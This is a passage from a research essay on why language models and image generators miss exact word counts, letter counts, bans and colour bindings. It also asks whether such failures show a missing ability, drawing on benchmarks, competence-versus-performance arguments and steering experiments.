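The 36.9% and 18.7% come from a second run, in which the plain instruction scored 49.2%. "Do not use more or fewer than N words", which is close to what a frustrated user might type, lowered compliance by ten points. The double negative "Do not fail to" did as well as the plain instruction, so negation alone does not explain the losses. In a further test with nine models, a longer affirmative sentence lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and one that put the number at the end lowered it by 18.2.

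When Guo and colleagues asked image generators for "3 times 4 watermelons", the odd English may have caused some of the failures. Odd wording is a weaker explanation for the language models' errors. All five people who checked the instructions agreed that "no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet the models did 12 points worse with it. The best wording also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N", which lowered its score from 80.7% to 24.0%.

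Tests of how often models used a particular word gave similar results. Six models used a given keyword exactly once 77.4% of the time when asked to, but only 44.3% of the time when the instruction began with what to avoid. In nearly all the extra failures, the models left the keyword out.

Models have more trouble matching a requested length when the text is long. *LIFEBench* (2025) scored 26 models on how closely they matched the requested length, and 23 scored below 60. The best three, o3-mini (75.4), Claude Sonnet with thinking (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0), all reason before they answer. For texts of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40. Newer models may do better, since the models tested are now more than a year old.

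### Letters inside tokens

The best-known counting failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the model receives one vector for each piece. The input doesn't list the letters in each piece. As *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains, the model must have learned which letters each token contains before it can count them. It must then add the zero, one and two r's in the three pieces.

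*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models how many characters a word contains. When the models answered without thinking, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words that fit in one token to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. Part of that drop would happen with any tokenizer, because words with more tokens usually have more letters to count.

The researchers therefore also used random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers cut these into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English words, so each token hides fewer letters. Of 197 comparisons across six tasks, 25 showed a clear difference between words and random strings. The random strings were easier in 23 of those, even though the models had seen the words far more often.

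Language models miscount letters partly because tokenization hides the spelling, but a model that knows the spelling still has to keep a total. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy at counting a given letter depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word.

Larger models now handle short words fairly reliably. With four worked examples and no thinking, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters counted characters correctly 69.8% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 95.8% of the time. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the strawberry error as something models made "until recently". But when Larni and colleagues asked models for the characters between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

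Reasoning accounts for only part of the progress. It should help, because writing a word out letter by letter turns hidden letters into visible tokens. For words of six tokens or more, models that used thinking reached 75% and those that did not reached 46.2%, but the two groups did not contain the same models. Comparisons within one model are less favourable. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the easier tasks, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's palindrome-recognition score from 95.2% to 88.6%.

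Running code removes the difficulty, since a one-line program can count letters or words exactly. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Larni and colleagues let the models run code, so their scores measure the models without tools. An assistant that can run code may get the same questions right if it uses a program instead of answering directly.

### A word the model must not use

Image benchmarks for negation left out the control prompt that never mentions the forbidden thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) included the equivalent for text. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is", and asked for a single word. Half the runs also included an instruction not to use the obvious answer.

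Let P₀ be the probability that the model gives the obvious answer without the ban. The chance that it breaks the ban is then roughly

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

This gives 5% when P₀ is near 0 and 45% when it is near 1. The ban helps considerably, since without it a model with P₀ near 1 would almost always say "Paris", but the ban fails more often when P₀ is higher. P₀ predicts the average failure rate well, though it predicts the result poorly for individual prompts.

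Naming the banned word can also make the model more likely to use it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the ban and in 13% of those where it complied, or about one prompt in six overall. The increase was largest where the word was unlikely without the ban. In the 62 failures where that initial probability (P₀) was below 0.2, the ban raised it by 0.41 on average.

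Rana also looked for the cause inside the network. The model attended to "Paris" and overlooked "Do not" about as often when it complied (93%) as when it failed (90%), so this pattern does not seem to explain the failures. The two cases diverged only in the last six of 28 layers, where some components raise the word's score and others lower it. In failures, the components that raise the score had a stronger effect and those that lower it had a weaker one. Replacing the late layers' activations with those from a run without the ban undid the suppression in successful cases, which is good evidence that the ban takes effect in those layers.

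These prompts are an unusually hard test because the forbidden word is the only good answer. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of related ones. Using a word with the same root as a forbidden one also counted as a violation. Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description 34.0% of the time without being given the forbidden words and 91.2% of the time when the prompt listed them. Steering the model's internal states away from the forbidden words, without naming them in the prompt, raised the rate to only 55.7%.

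Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a stronger backfire. They told nine open models not to mention something, added as many as 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. It was often elevated, especially when the added text was about a related subject. But their main baseline is the word's probability after a very long stretch of text, not after a prompt that never named the word, so some of the rise may come from having mentioned the word recently. Several of the models were also old or had no training in following instructions, and gpt-oss-20b, one of the newest, showed little or no effect.

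*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read a banned concept from a model's internal vectors much more easily than one the text never mentioned, but less easily than one it mentioned plainly. This matches the pictures in which "no streetlights" made streetlights somewhat fainter but did not remove them.

Banning a letter combines negation with the spelling problem, because the model must know which tokens contain the letter. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that 15 models tended to use a forbidden letter either almost immediately or not at all. In the same study, when instructions contradicted each other, the models tended to follow a demand to include something concrete over a more abstract demand to avoid something.

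A ban on a whole topic is even broader, because no list of words can cover it. Rana suggests naming a category, as in "Do not mention any cities", to keep "Paris" out of the prompt, but does not test whether this works.

### The em dash

ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users told it to stop, a well-known example of a language model failing to follow a ban. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow the instruction, in a post quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. The fix applied to custom instructions, a setting for standing requests. Heise's *Sam Altman* reported that OpenAI had confirmed ChatGPT would keep using em dashes unless the user asked it not to.

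Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured the habit in essays of about 1,000 words. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Ban on formatting | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Ban on formatting and em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explicit ban removed two-thirds of GPT-4.1's em dashes, but a user who wanted none would hardly notice the improvement. If the remaining dashes fell at random, a 1,000-word essay would have an e^(−3.86), or about 2%, chance of containing none. A punctuation ban has to hold everywhere the mark would fit, and a long text has many such places.

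All four models received identically worded instructions, so the differences come from the models. GPT-5.4 had an easy task because it rarely used em dashes anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 used them about as often as DeepSeek V3 when unrestricted and stopped completely when told to, so an instruction can overcome a strong habit. Freeburg attributes the difference to how each developer trained its model after the initial training on text, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. The theory that em dashes are a remnant of Markdown, the formatting language of much technical writing on the web, has less support. The only direct evidence is that a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training used four em dashes in 8,186 words.

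### Which property belongs to whom

In text, binding means keeping track of who has what. If a passage states that Ann has the red cup and Bob has the blue one, a language model has to link blue with Bob to correctly predict the next word after "The blue cup belongs to". Its training therefore penalises it for ignoring such pairs, which CLIP's training rarely did.

In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models link names to attributes with tags called binding IDs. The vectors for "Ann" and "red" share one tag, the vectors for "Bob" and "blue" share another, and the model answers a question by matching tags. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of this idea. Researchers average the model's internal vectors over many prompts that ask about the first person mentioned, and again over prompts that ask about the second.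 In a new prompt that asks about Ann, the first person mentioned, they subtract the first average from the model's vectors and add the second. If the model relies on tags, it should now answer with Bob's colour, even though the question still names Ann.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) complicates this picture. It examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that they combine three mechanisms. The first looks up a pair by its position in the text. This works well for the first and last pairs, but in the middle the model cannot tell neighbouring pairs apart by position alone. The other two are more precise. One finds the answer through the word bound to it, and the other follows a direct pointer to the answer.

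A long list of people and properties should therefore cause the most errors in the middle, when the other two mechanisms don't compensate for imprecise information about position. CLIP's first layer also relies on position, linking a colour to the nearest noun, and has little other information to use. This may be why language models bind better than older image generators, though the study measured how models find an answer, not how often people encounter such errors.

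### Stating a rule and then breaking it

A language model can state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised the error.

The researchers' argument concerns what an exam can show. Let f(x) be how someone judges example x of a concept, and f*(x) the correct judgement. A keystone set S is a small set of questions that, for people, settles the matter:

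if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this apparent understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages of legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but it is scaled so that guessing, which gets half the answers wrong, counts as 100%. About 28% of the answers were therefore wrong.

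*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study tested no people. The objection is fair and weakens the claim that no human would fail this way. The reply also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, but the study scaled only the rate for recognising examples. The reply's author doubts that people would do as badly, even at the halved rates. The models tested are now old, and the study does not show how far later ones have closed the gap.

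Stating the rule in the prompt does not eliminate these errors either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt told the model to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer if it found a counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer. Similarly, in one example from *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of at least 150 words each to meet a 300-word minimum, then wrote too little. The paper does not estimate how common this problem is.

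A language model can also get better at following a rule while getting worse at stating it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of its answers. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked which ingredients it avoided, it named fewer than before the training. Following a rule and stating it seem to be partly separate abilities, just as a unified model can recognise yellow broccoli and still draw it green.

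### Drafts, corrections and blocked words

Both kinds of generator are better at producing rough amounts than exact ones, and both tend to fall back on patterns common in their training data when a request conflicts with them. They differ most in what can happen between the request and the output.

A language model that reasons first can write a draft, check it against the instructions and revise it before the user sees anything. On the Taboo cards, gpt-oss-20b produced valid descriptions 72.2% of the time with reasoning off and 97.4% with it on. With reasoning on, it used none of the listed words, and its few remaining violations were words that shared a root with them. Without reasoning, a model cannot revise what it has already written, so an answer still in mid-sentence at its eighth word is already wrong.

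Software can also enforce a ban on words directly. Before each token, Candussio and colleagues set the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the sampler could not choose it. In a second version, the software let the model write freely, deleted any forbidden word as soon as it was complete, and resumed from that point with the word's first token blocked. With the first method, 98.5% of Gemma's descriptions were valid, and with the second, 96.4% were. Most of the invalid descriptions contained the word they were supposed to hint at, which was not on the blocked list.

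Software can stop a language model from producing a word by blocking its tokens, but it can't block a lamp in an image generator the same way, because a lamp is not a token. A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, but no step checks the emerging image against the request. An autoregressive image generator can use the parts it has already produced but cannot replace them.

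## Does a failed instruction show a missing ability?

An image model that keeps drawing cars when asked for a street with no cars can probably still draw an empty street if the prompt describes a deserted street and never mentions cars. The failures show that the first wording doesn't work. Whether they also show that the model lacks an ability depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

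### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. People abandon sentences halfway and break grammatical rules they know. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with no distractions or memory limits, so linguists have to infer the rules from imperfect evidence.

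Psychologists who study infants and animals use the distinction between performance and competence to decide what a failure means. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should do the same. Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface, which shows that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity because they have poor control of their hands.

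Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Firestone describes a similar case in which nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two abstract shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether they were the same. Neither blurry vision nor a restricted set of answers could explain this failure.

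*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. This avoids the word "knowledge", which fits a speaker better than an image generator. For an image generator, performance is what it draws from an ordinary prompt, and competence is what it could draw given some suitable input or steering. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people readily doubt that a language model's good score shows competence, but tend to accept that a bad score shows a lack of it.

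### When a model counts as able

"Some suitable input" could cover almost anything. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make it stricter. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their full definition is a conditional:

*A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across requests: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.*

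Background conditions are things around the model that a tester can vary, such as the wording of the prompt and the sampling method. "Trying" is a technical term here and implies no intention. To test for it, a researcher changes something that matters to the task and checks that the output changes, then changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when the question reads "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt instead begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer is still correct, but it doesn't change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

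Harding and Sharadin developed this account for language models and left other kinds of model to later work, but it also applies fairly well to image generators. If a prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, changing "red" to "green" should turn the cube green, and changing "a red cube" to "a cube coloured red" should leave it red. Any rewording may also change the rest of the picture, so the comparison has to be limited to the property being tested.

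Harding and Sharadin's standard distinguishes a model that isn't trying to follow an instruction from one that tries and fails. When Yue and Vance requested more than ten objects, the number FLUX.1-dev drew didn't depend on the number requested, so by that standard it wasn't trying to match it. Qwen-Image usually drew more objects when asked for more, but seldom the exact number, which looks more like trying and usually failing.

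Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards outputs that don't count as attempts and judges the rest. It is hard to apply to FLUX.1-dev because almost nothing would be left to judge, and the claim that a model would succeed if it tried can't be false in the ordinary way when the model never tries. They discuss a similar case, a model whose training has made it incapable of even attempting hate speech. Intuitively the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that the model can actually take some action that would typically lead to success. Under that requirement, if a model disregards the number under every condition tested, that is evidence that it lacks the ability.

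### From a failure to a conclusion

Someone who infers from a failed prompt that a model lacks an ability is relying on four premises:

1. The request was clear.
2. The request reached the generator.
3. The scoring was correct.
4. Other ways of getting the result failed too.

The failure must also be more than bad luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, because unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer could each have caused it. If a model succeeds with probability p on each seed, the chance that n seeds all fail is

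(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 53% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing four times in a row, so four failures are only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In Bhatnagar's test, 1,024 seeds produced no correct picture of a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. By the same 5% standard, the success rate for that prompt is below about 0.3%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability as this probability, within a fixed computing budget. Some tasks are practically impossible for a model, some are reliably solvable, and others lie in between, where a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Many of the prompts that image generators get wrong are in this middle group, so there is no plain yes or no answer to whether the model can follow them.

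### A request that is clear to people

Some requests are unclear or impossible, such as "3 times 4 watermelons" and LogicVal's contradictory prompts. But people who check the same images mostly agree on which ones match their prompts, and "exactly five apples" is a clear request.

A better objection is that a generator learns its English from captions, so a prompt that is clear to people may be unclear to the model. Just as "broccoli" can come to mean green broccoli, "strawberry" may come to mean a red fruit, which would make "a yellow strawberry" close to a contradiction.

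Firestone's discussion suggests that a model can fail to follow an instruction because it doesn't understand the words, even if it could produce the image. English speakers who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin have a real gap in their knowledge, and so does a generator that can't interpret "yellow strawberry". But the generator might still be able to draw a yellow strawberry from some other input. "The model can't do it" can mean that it can't interpret the prompt or that it can't draw the image, and many disagreements about failed prompts probably come from confusing the two.

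### Between the prompt and the generator

A clear instruction may not reach the generator intact. A rewriter may change it, CLIP may cut off the end, or the text encoder may encode unclearly which colour belongs to which object. Abdulrahman and colleagues made Qwen-Image-2.1 follow prompts better by retraining only its text encoder, so the failures that disappeared came from the old encoder rather than the generator.

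Whether that refutes the claim of a missing ability depends on what "the model" includes. Harding and Sharadin propose that the model includes whatever stays fixed across all its evaluations. People who use a finished product never replace its text encoder, so for them an error in the encoder is the model's error. For a researcher who swaps encoders to study the generator, a failure with one encoder is only weak evidence that the generator lacks the ability.

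It is also hard to tell whether a generator has received a request in a form it can use. In Yue and Vance's test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's text vectors carried information about large numbers, but the size of the crowds it drew hardly depended on the number requested. A classifier trained to find a number in a vector may succeed even if the generator can't use the number in that form. CLIP similarly makes little use of the colour pairings in its own text vectors.

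### What the test demands besides the ability

Bad scoring is the easiest problem to fix. GenEval's software rejected many Gemini 2.5 Flash Image pictures that human raters accepted, so some of the model's apparent failures were scoring errors. A model can also pass without following the instruction, as when it is asked for a cup that isn't flying and draws an ordinary cup.

Even a correctly scored test can measure the wrong thing if it requires more than the ability it is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf call these extra requirements auxiliary task demands, and their main example comes from Hu and Frank. To find out whether a language model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or compare the probabilities that the model gives the two sentences. The two methods give different results,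 and models often do better on the probability comparison. Asking the model also requires it to judge sentences, which is a separate skill from using grammar.

Counting can be an auxiliary demand as well. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without code. LogicVal has the same problem, because most of GPT-Image-2's failures there were miscounts. The model's score fairly measures whether the picture matches the prompt, but greatly understates how well the model handles the logical condition.

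Simpler tests with human raters avoid most of these problems, and many failures remain. When prompts told FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image to leave something out, raters still saw it in most of the pictures. Neither the software nor an extra demand can explain failures like a tiger appearing in a clearing that should have none.

### How many other methods are enough

Gan and colleagues found that searching for a better prompt raised scores, and generating more images raised them further. With eight criteria, the best of five DALL·E 3 images scored 19.1% before the search and 36.4% after it, while the average image after the search scored 12.7%. A tester who generated one image from the original prompt would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

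Millière and Rathkopf describe two other obstacles that better wording may not remove. One is too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can pass its internal state through the same layers many times before it answers. One test sentence says that someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few passes but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more passes, with no change to its weights or the question.

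The other obstacle is interference. Networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock) can learn a general method but still get new problems wrong because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. Something similar may happen when a generator's usual picture of a scene overrides the prompt. SAP avoids this problem by starting its floating coin as a leaf.

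Showing that a model lacks an ability cannot require trying every method, because there is always another one to try. Harding and Sharadin's procedure requires only "several" sets of background conditions. A missing ability becomes more probable as more varied methods fail, especially methods that have worked for something else. The search in ConceptMix++ clearly improved DALL·E 3's scores for shapes but barely changed its scores for numbers. Because the improvement in shapes showed that the search could reveal an ability, its failure on numbers is better evidence of a missing ability than the failure of a method that has never been shown to work. However, every step of the search used words, so it did not test whether a nonverbal method would do better.

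### A small model with a hidden ability

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which instructions fail but another method succeeds. They trained small diffusion models on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of circles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and none of small blue ones. They then tested whether a model would combine "small" and "blue" when asked. The instructions were short lists of numbers giving the colour and size rather than sentences, and separately trained classifiers checked the results.

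Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced pictures close to one of the training groups. When size differed more visibly than colour in the training pictures, for example, the circle came out small but red. The models also learned a property faster when it changed the pictures more. Later, the errors changed direction fairly suddenly, and the pictures began to move towards the correct combination. Park and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to control colour and size separately at that point, even though the pictures were still wrong.

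They tested this with saved copies of the models from different stages of training. The ordinary method was to give the model the numbers for small and blue. A second method changed the internal vector h that the model computes from those numbers:

h′ = h + α · h_blue − β · h_large

where h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that lie along the directions for blue and large, and α and β set how strongly to add one and remove the other. A third method, which they call overprompting, asked for a more intense blue than usual.

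Over five training runs, ordinary requests for small blue circles reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in others. Changing the internal vector and overprompting both produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps in every run. Before then, none of these methods worked, and neither did raising the guidance weight. Success at 6,000 steps therefore depended on something the model had learned by then.

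Two details weaken the result slightly. The researchers tried several strengths for each intervention, and for overprompting they reported the best of five. The colours in these runs were also muted, so asking for a more intense blue changed the request as well as emphasising it. Neither detail explains why every run began to succeed at about the same stage. In another experiment, the researchers put the final model's conditioning network, which turns the input numbers into h, into earlier copies of the model. This produced the right circles early for some seeds but not for others. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the late stage of training consists mostly of learning to translate requests.

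The experiment with faces is closer to real use. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. After two million steps, ordinary requests for a woman with a hat still gave mostly women without hats, although changing the internal vector had begun to produce hats at around 500,000 steps. The result was weaker in a version that left out smiling women, where the pictures moved towards the missing combination during training but didn't fully reach it.

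They also tested the strawberry problem directly. The training set had red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and the researchers deleted the word "red" from some of the triangles' captions, much as people writing captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red. The more often they deleted it, the longer the model took to learn to draw a blue triangle. At high levels the requested blue triangle came out purple, and when no triangle's caption contained "red", it came out red. A simple formula describes this:

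L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

Here z₁ is the colour, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, z₂ is the shape, α is the percentage of captions without the colour, and s is 0.01. L is lowest when z₁ = 1 − 0.01α. When half the captions lack "red", training therefore pushes the model towards a colour halfway between red and blue. Even then, overprompting produced blue triangles every time after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

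Park and colleagues' experiments used circles and triangles, which are much simpler than a street scene. Each property had two values and its own place in the conditioning, a separation that real text encoders don't provide, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. They showed that overprompting can also help Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only as a demonstration. Later results on full-sized generators are mixed. Abdulrahman and colleagues (2026) got better pictures from an unchanged generator by retraining the encoder. But when Yue and Vance (2026) amplified the number word in the conditioning, which is a form of overprompting, large numbers still had no clear effect, so emphasis that reveals an ability to use colour may not reveal an ability to count.

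### Using a generator as a classifier

A generator can also be tested without drawing anything. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, gave three versions of Stable Diffusion finished pictures and asked which of several captions fitted best. The method adds known noise ε to a picture at 30 noise levels and has the model predict the noise under each caption. The caption with the smallest total error wins:

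chosen caption = argmin_c Σ_t w_t · ‖ε − ε(z_t, c)‖²

where z_t is the noisy picture at level t and w_t is the weight given to that level. Zhao and colleagues did much the same with rabbits to find out which numbers FLUX.1-dev could tell apart.

On ten sets of test pictures, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the best model at judging spatial position, but CLIP usually did better on other tasks, and the generators were weak at counting. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored lower overall than its predecessors (39% against 43%), although it draws complicated scenes far better. If generators could recognise whatever they can draw, the newest model should have scored highest.

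The noise levels explained much of this. The caption barely affects the prediction when there is very little noise, and the original picture hardly matters when there is a lot, so only some levels in between are informative. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was especially sensitive to which levels were used. When Jeong and colleagues used 5% of the test collection to learn how much weight to give each level, the model's accuracy at matching properties to objects in pictures of simple shapes rose from 63% to 98%.

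The learned weights probably did not supply the answer, because each weight depends only on the noise level and so is the same for the correct caption and for one with the properties swapped. The weights can change how much each level counts, but any difference between the two captions must come from the generator's own predictions. The test is therefore good evidence that the network registers which property belongs to which object, at least for simple shapes.

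Recognising a correct picture is still different from drawing one. Jeong and colleagues compared the two by having each model classify its own pictures, which were made from GenEval prompts and checked by three people. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium gave two objects the right colours in 252 of 400 pictures, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did so in 18. The models that drew better also classified their own correct pictures better, with a correlation of 0.77, though some of these figures rest on very few pictures. For example, only six of Stable Diffusion 1.5's position pictures were correct. Classification accuracy dropped on pictures made by a different model, by up to 38% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on prompts with two objects. A failed classification, like a failed prompt, therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since an unfamiliar style of picture can hide what the model is able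 to distinguish.

### When the steering supplies the answer

Success under steering can also mislead. If a researcher replaces the noisy grid with a photograph of twelve apples just before the last step, almost any generator will return twelve apples, even if it cannot follow the word "twelve" in a prompt. Counting every kind of intervention as evidence of ability would therefore imply that almost any generator can draw anything.

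Harding and Sharadin face this problem with prompts, because a prompt can contain the answer and the model can succeed by repeating it. Their definition excludes such cases because copying best explains the output. They also hold that sufficiently complex additions around a model create a new model. By that standard, Stable Diffusion XL with CountGen attached is a different system from the base model, and the better counts should be credited to the combination.

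Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new one, but they count success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. Xie and colleagues briefly trained Harmon further, which greatly improved its binding but barely changed its counting. By that reasoning, the original model was much closer to correct binding than to correct counting.

Changing the request while keeping the steering the same can help show whether the steering removes an obstacle or supplies the answer. If the image follows the new request, the model is still working out the answer, but if it follows the steering, the answer came from outside. Some methods have to build new steering for each prompt, so for them the check is whether building it already solves the problem. Working out where to put twelve boxes for "twelve apples" does, because it turns the number into a layout.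 Adding "blue" and removing "large" for a small blue circle doesn't, because the request already specifies the color and size.

A second check is to apply the same steering to a model that hasn't learned the ability. Steering failed on Park and colleagues' early copies, which were such models, whereas the photograph of twelve apples would work even on these copies.

Most studies didn't run either check, so several of the verdicts below rely on how the method works rather than on a direct test.

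| Error | Method | What the picture follows | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Attend-and-Excite | The prompt, since the method contains no colours | The generator can give objects the right colours in simple scenes |
| Binding | SynGen | Partly the method, which specifies the words that belong together | The generator can draw the pairs once something else has identified them |
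| Binding | Reweighted classifier | The caption, since every caption gets the same weights | The network can tell correct pairs from swapped ones |
| Counting | CountGen | The outlines, which an algorithm has counted | The generator can keep objects separate |
| Counting | Grid of copied objects | The grid (50–64% of images), rarely the prompt (at most 3.5%) | The generator can preserve a number of objects that it receives |
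| Counting | Best seeds for each number | Unclear, since the researchers chose seeds separately for each number | Some starting noise suits some numbers |
| Negation | Negative prompt | The negative prompt, through the subtraction | The generator can leave the thing out |
| Negation | NegationCLIP | The prompt, but through a retrained encoder | The generator can leave the thing out when the encoder conveys "no" |

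The best evidence of an ability that ordinary prompts failed to bring out comes from binding, the matching of attributes such as colours to objects. Attend-and-Excite improved colours without using any information about them, and the classifier weights can't distinguish a correct caption from a swapped one. SynGen's larger gains are less informative because it supplies the pairing of colours with objects, which is a good part of the task.

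For negation, the table mainly shows that generators can draw scenes without the forbidden thing, which few people would doubt. A negative prompt replaces "no" with a subtraction, so it doesn't test whether the model can interpret the word. NegationCLIP does test this, but its developers had to train the encoder to handle absence, and the benefit nearly disappeared on NegT2IBench. Some of the successes may also be accidental.

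The case for a missing ability is strongest for exact counts above ten. Every method in the table that produces the right number gets it from an algorithm, a person or a seed chosen for that number. This conclusion would change only if one fixed adjustment made the generator produce twelve objects for "twelve" and seventeen for "seventeen". Zhao and colleagues' modified noise doesn't meet that standard, because the number was converted into a layout of boxes before the generator started.
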